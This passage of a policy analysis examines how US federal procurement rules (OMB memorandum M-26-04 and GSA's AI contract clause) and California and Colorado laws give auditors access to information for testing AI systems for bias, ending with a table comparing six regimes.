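American federal agencies have more say over language models as customers than as regulators. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out what they must ask of anyone who sells them one. Russell Vought, who directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), wrote this memorandum, better known as M-26-04. It implements the July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", whose two principles are that models should be truthful and admit uncertainty, and that they should be neutral rather than favour "ideological dogmas".

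Every request for bids must ask for four things, which form the minimum threshold:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which often summarises the training process, the known risks and the benchmark scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the model, can ask for information under an enhanced threshold. Vought gives these examples:

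- Training and configuration: steps that affect factual accuracy, system prompts, the types of output that filters block, the use of red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad outputs) against bias, any training done abroad, and any changes made to satisfy another government's rules.
- Evaluations: the vendor's own bias tests, with results and methods, and its scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy.
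- Controls: tools for customising the model's instructions, comparing outputs and showing their sources.
- Changes by third parties: filters, prompts or fine-tuning added by a vendor that did not develop the model.

The memorandum also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights". An agency therefore gets summaries of development records and the same black-box access as any customer. The system prompts are the most useful item for an auditor, because a single sentence in one can change a model's answers to thousands of people. But neither list includes selection rates or error rates by group, so an agency could collect everything on both and still not know whether the model rates CVs from Black and White applicants differently. Vought's example of a bias test is pairs of prompts on political topics, the kind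 of test Anthropic published.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects mainly that vendors evaluate their own models. They choose the tests, can tune a model to do well on popular ones, and benefit from the results. An earlier OMB memorandum required independent evaluation when agencies buy AI, but M-26-04 does not mention it. Hickok also finds the requirement for cards too vague, since it sets no minimum level of detail and does not make vendors disclose where the data came from. The card for xAI's Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias".

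These criticisms are largely right. An agency can use an enhanced request to learn how the vendor tested, and could then repeat the test, but it isn't obliged to do either. Hickok's complaint that user reports go to the vendor instead of the government is weaker, because the memorandum also directs agencies to set up their own process for staff to report bad outputs. Hickok has campaigned for stricter purchasing rules through the Center for AI and Digital Policy, so this is an advocate's reading, but readers can easily check most of it against the memorandum's text.

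Timing limits the policy further. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. They need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", or at the latest before extending them. xAI's 18-month contract, signed in September 2025, runs until about March 2027. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

### The federal contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole government, turned these principles into contract terms. It published a first draft in March 2026 and a revision on 17 June. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency issued a final version after receiving more than 75 comments. The final version, a "class deviation" that applies without formal rulemaking, took effect on 19 October. A rulemaking with another round of comments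 is due to follow.

| | March draft | June revision | October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow the two principles | "Ensure" that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Documents on request | Decision logic, known biases, methods of testing for bias | No duty to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets | Documents and testing methods tied to the principles |
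| Government's own tests | At any time, with benchmarks it need not disclose | The same, but it must explain a finding of bias that it acts on | Automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content" |
| If the model fails | Suspension until fixed; contractor pays to remove it after termination | Written notice and a chance to fix it first; a cap on costs | Suspension at any time; costs capped at 25% of the order |

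The right to test is more useful to an auditor than anything in M-26-04. The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required contractors to provide tools for automatically running the government's benchmarks on the system in use. This is black-box access with good protection against cheating, because a vendor that does not know the questions or the test date cannot prepare answers or swap in a better model for the day. The government could use it to run paired tests on names or dialects as well as on politics.

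Vendors disliked the secrecy of the government's benchmarks. According to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, the June revision kept the benchmarks secret, but the government would have to reveal them when it cited bias as the reason for acting against a contractor. The revision also made the contractor's duty stricter by replacing "commercial efforts" with "ensure", and dropped the March draft's example of an ideological dogma, "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion".

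The October version dropped most of the language about principles. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" and called the requirement unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted the government to test for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Her objection is serious because nobody can check compliance with an undefined term the way a vendor can check a parity gap against a limit, and officials could use such a term to punish a vendor whose answers they dislike.

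All three versions also require contractors to report within seven days any change that materially increases bias in the outputs. The March draft would have given the government access to a major new model for 30 days before the old one was withdrawn, or 15 days for a minor one, if the contractor could reasonably arrange it. Officials could then have compared the two models before test results for the old one stopped applying.

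The final clause also gives contractors a small incentive to use a "fully open model", which it defines as one whose architecture, weights, code and datasets are all public. Contractors do not have to pass the clause's rules on foreign control down to the suppliers of such a model, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. The exemption does not cover models whose weights alone are public. An auditor with a fully open model would have almost everything except records of how agencies use it.

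### California's data summaries and Colorado's replacement law

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI that Californians can use must post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train it. The summary has to cover:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serve the system's purpose;
- the number of data points, for which a general range is enough, and what types they are;
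- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose;
- when the developer collected the data and first used them;
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

Everyone sees the same summary, which is roughly level 1a on the five-level scale of data disclosure, with a little of 1b. Most items in it matter more to copyright owners and privacy regulators than to a bias auditor. A developer does not have to state the mix of languages, the share of data from any one source, or how the data represent different groups. The EU's template for general-purpose models goes somewhat further by including the web domains from which the developer took the most text. An auditor could use this list to look for a political slant in the sources.

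Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have been the closest American counterpart to the EU's high-risk rules. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and required users to carry out impact assessments. The law never took effect. The legislature postponed it to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

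The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Developers must give the organisations that use their systems documentation on intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations. Those organisations must tell people when automated technology materially influences an important decision about them, and explain the decision if it goes against them. A rejected borrower may therefore learn which data affected the decision, and can have mistakes corrected. But an explanation of one decision doesn't show how the system treated anyone else. Rejected borrowers could not calculate a parity gap even by pooling their letters, because they would also need to know who got a loan.

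### Trade secrets and cost

Companies object to disclosure mainly because competitors could copy what they learn from it. xAI sued California over AB 2013, arguing that the law would take its trade secrets and compel it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continues. Lawmakers have mostly accepted the general concern about trade secrets. Cen and Alur note that California's privacy law, which calls for risk assessments, does not require a business to reveal them. GSA's June revision contained a similar exemption, apparently in direct response to industry concerns, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

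The trade secret objection doesn't apply to much of a bias audit, since selection rates and error rates reveal little to competitors. It is stronger for training data, where the mix of sources may be a real advantage. The AI Act gives a regulator bound by confidentiality access to such material, but allows access to source code only after other methods have failed. This protects the company but requires the public to trust the regulator. A blanket exemption for trade secrets is worse for auditors, because a vendor could use it to withhold the records that would explain a gap between groups.

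The other common complaint is the burden on contractors. Pullin and colleagues warned that GSA's June revision made contractors responsible for AI companies that have no contract with the government and may not know they are supplying it. A small reseller could hardly make a large AI developer hand over its bias tests. In M-26-04, Vought partly concedes this by telling agencies to consider how close a vendor is to the developer. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still saw provisions in the October version that could keep technology companies from selling to the government.

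Hickok argues that the extra work of disclosure is justified because AI can lead to wrongful arrests or the loss of benefits. The more than 20 procurement officials Hickok interviewed all wanted meaningful transparency and independent evaluation, but they are buyers, so their support is little evidence of how much work disclosure creates for sellers. A stronger argument is that some forms of disclosure take little work. Cen and Alur argue that one black-box test can be used on many different systems, whereas nobody can tailor an inspection of the whole training process to every product. If GSA ran a single set of tests on each model and shared the results with every agency, it could spare small resellers much of the paperwork.

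The table compares the six regimes as they stood in early December 2026.

| Regime | Status | Who sees what | Access this amounts to | Bias questions out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | In force, weakly enforced | Auditor: outputs and stated sex and race. Public: rates and ratios | Less than black-box | Error rates, causes, age, disability, people who did not state their group |
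| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Regulator: documents, data and, as a last resort, source code. Public: a database entry | Full data and development records for the regulator, very little for others | Gaps in real use, if nobody recorded group membership |
| US memorandum M-26-04 | In force until December 2027 | Agency: policies, cards and, if it asks, the vendor's bias tests | Summaries of development records, plus a customer's black-box access | Gaps between groups, unless the agency tests for them; make-up of the training data |
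| GSA contract clause | In effect since 19 October 2026, formal rule to follow | Government: documents on request and results of its own tests | Black-box access to the system in use | Causes inside the model; anything the public wants to check for itself |
| California AB 2013 | In force | Public: a summary of the training data | Description of data only | Proportions of groups in the data; all questions about outputs |
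| Colorado SB 26-189 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Users of a system: documentation. Individuals: an explanation of an adverse decision | Summaries of development records, and one decision at a time | Any comparison between groups |
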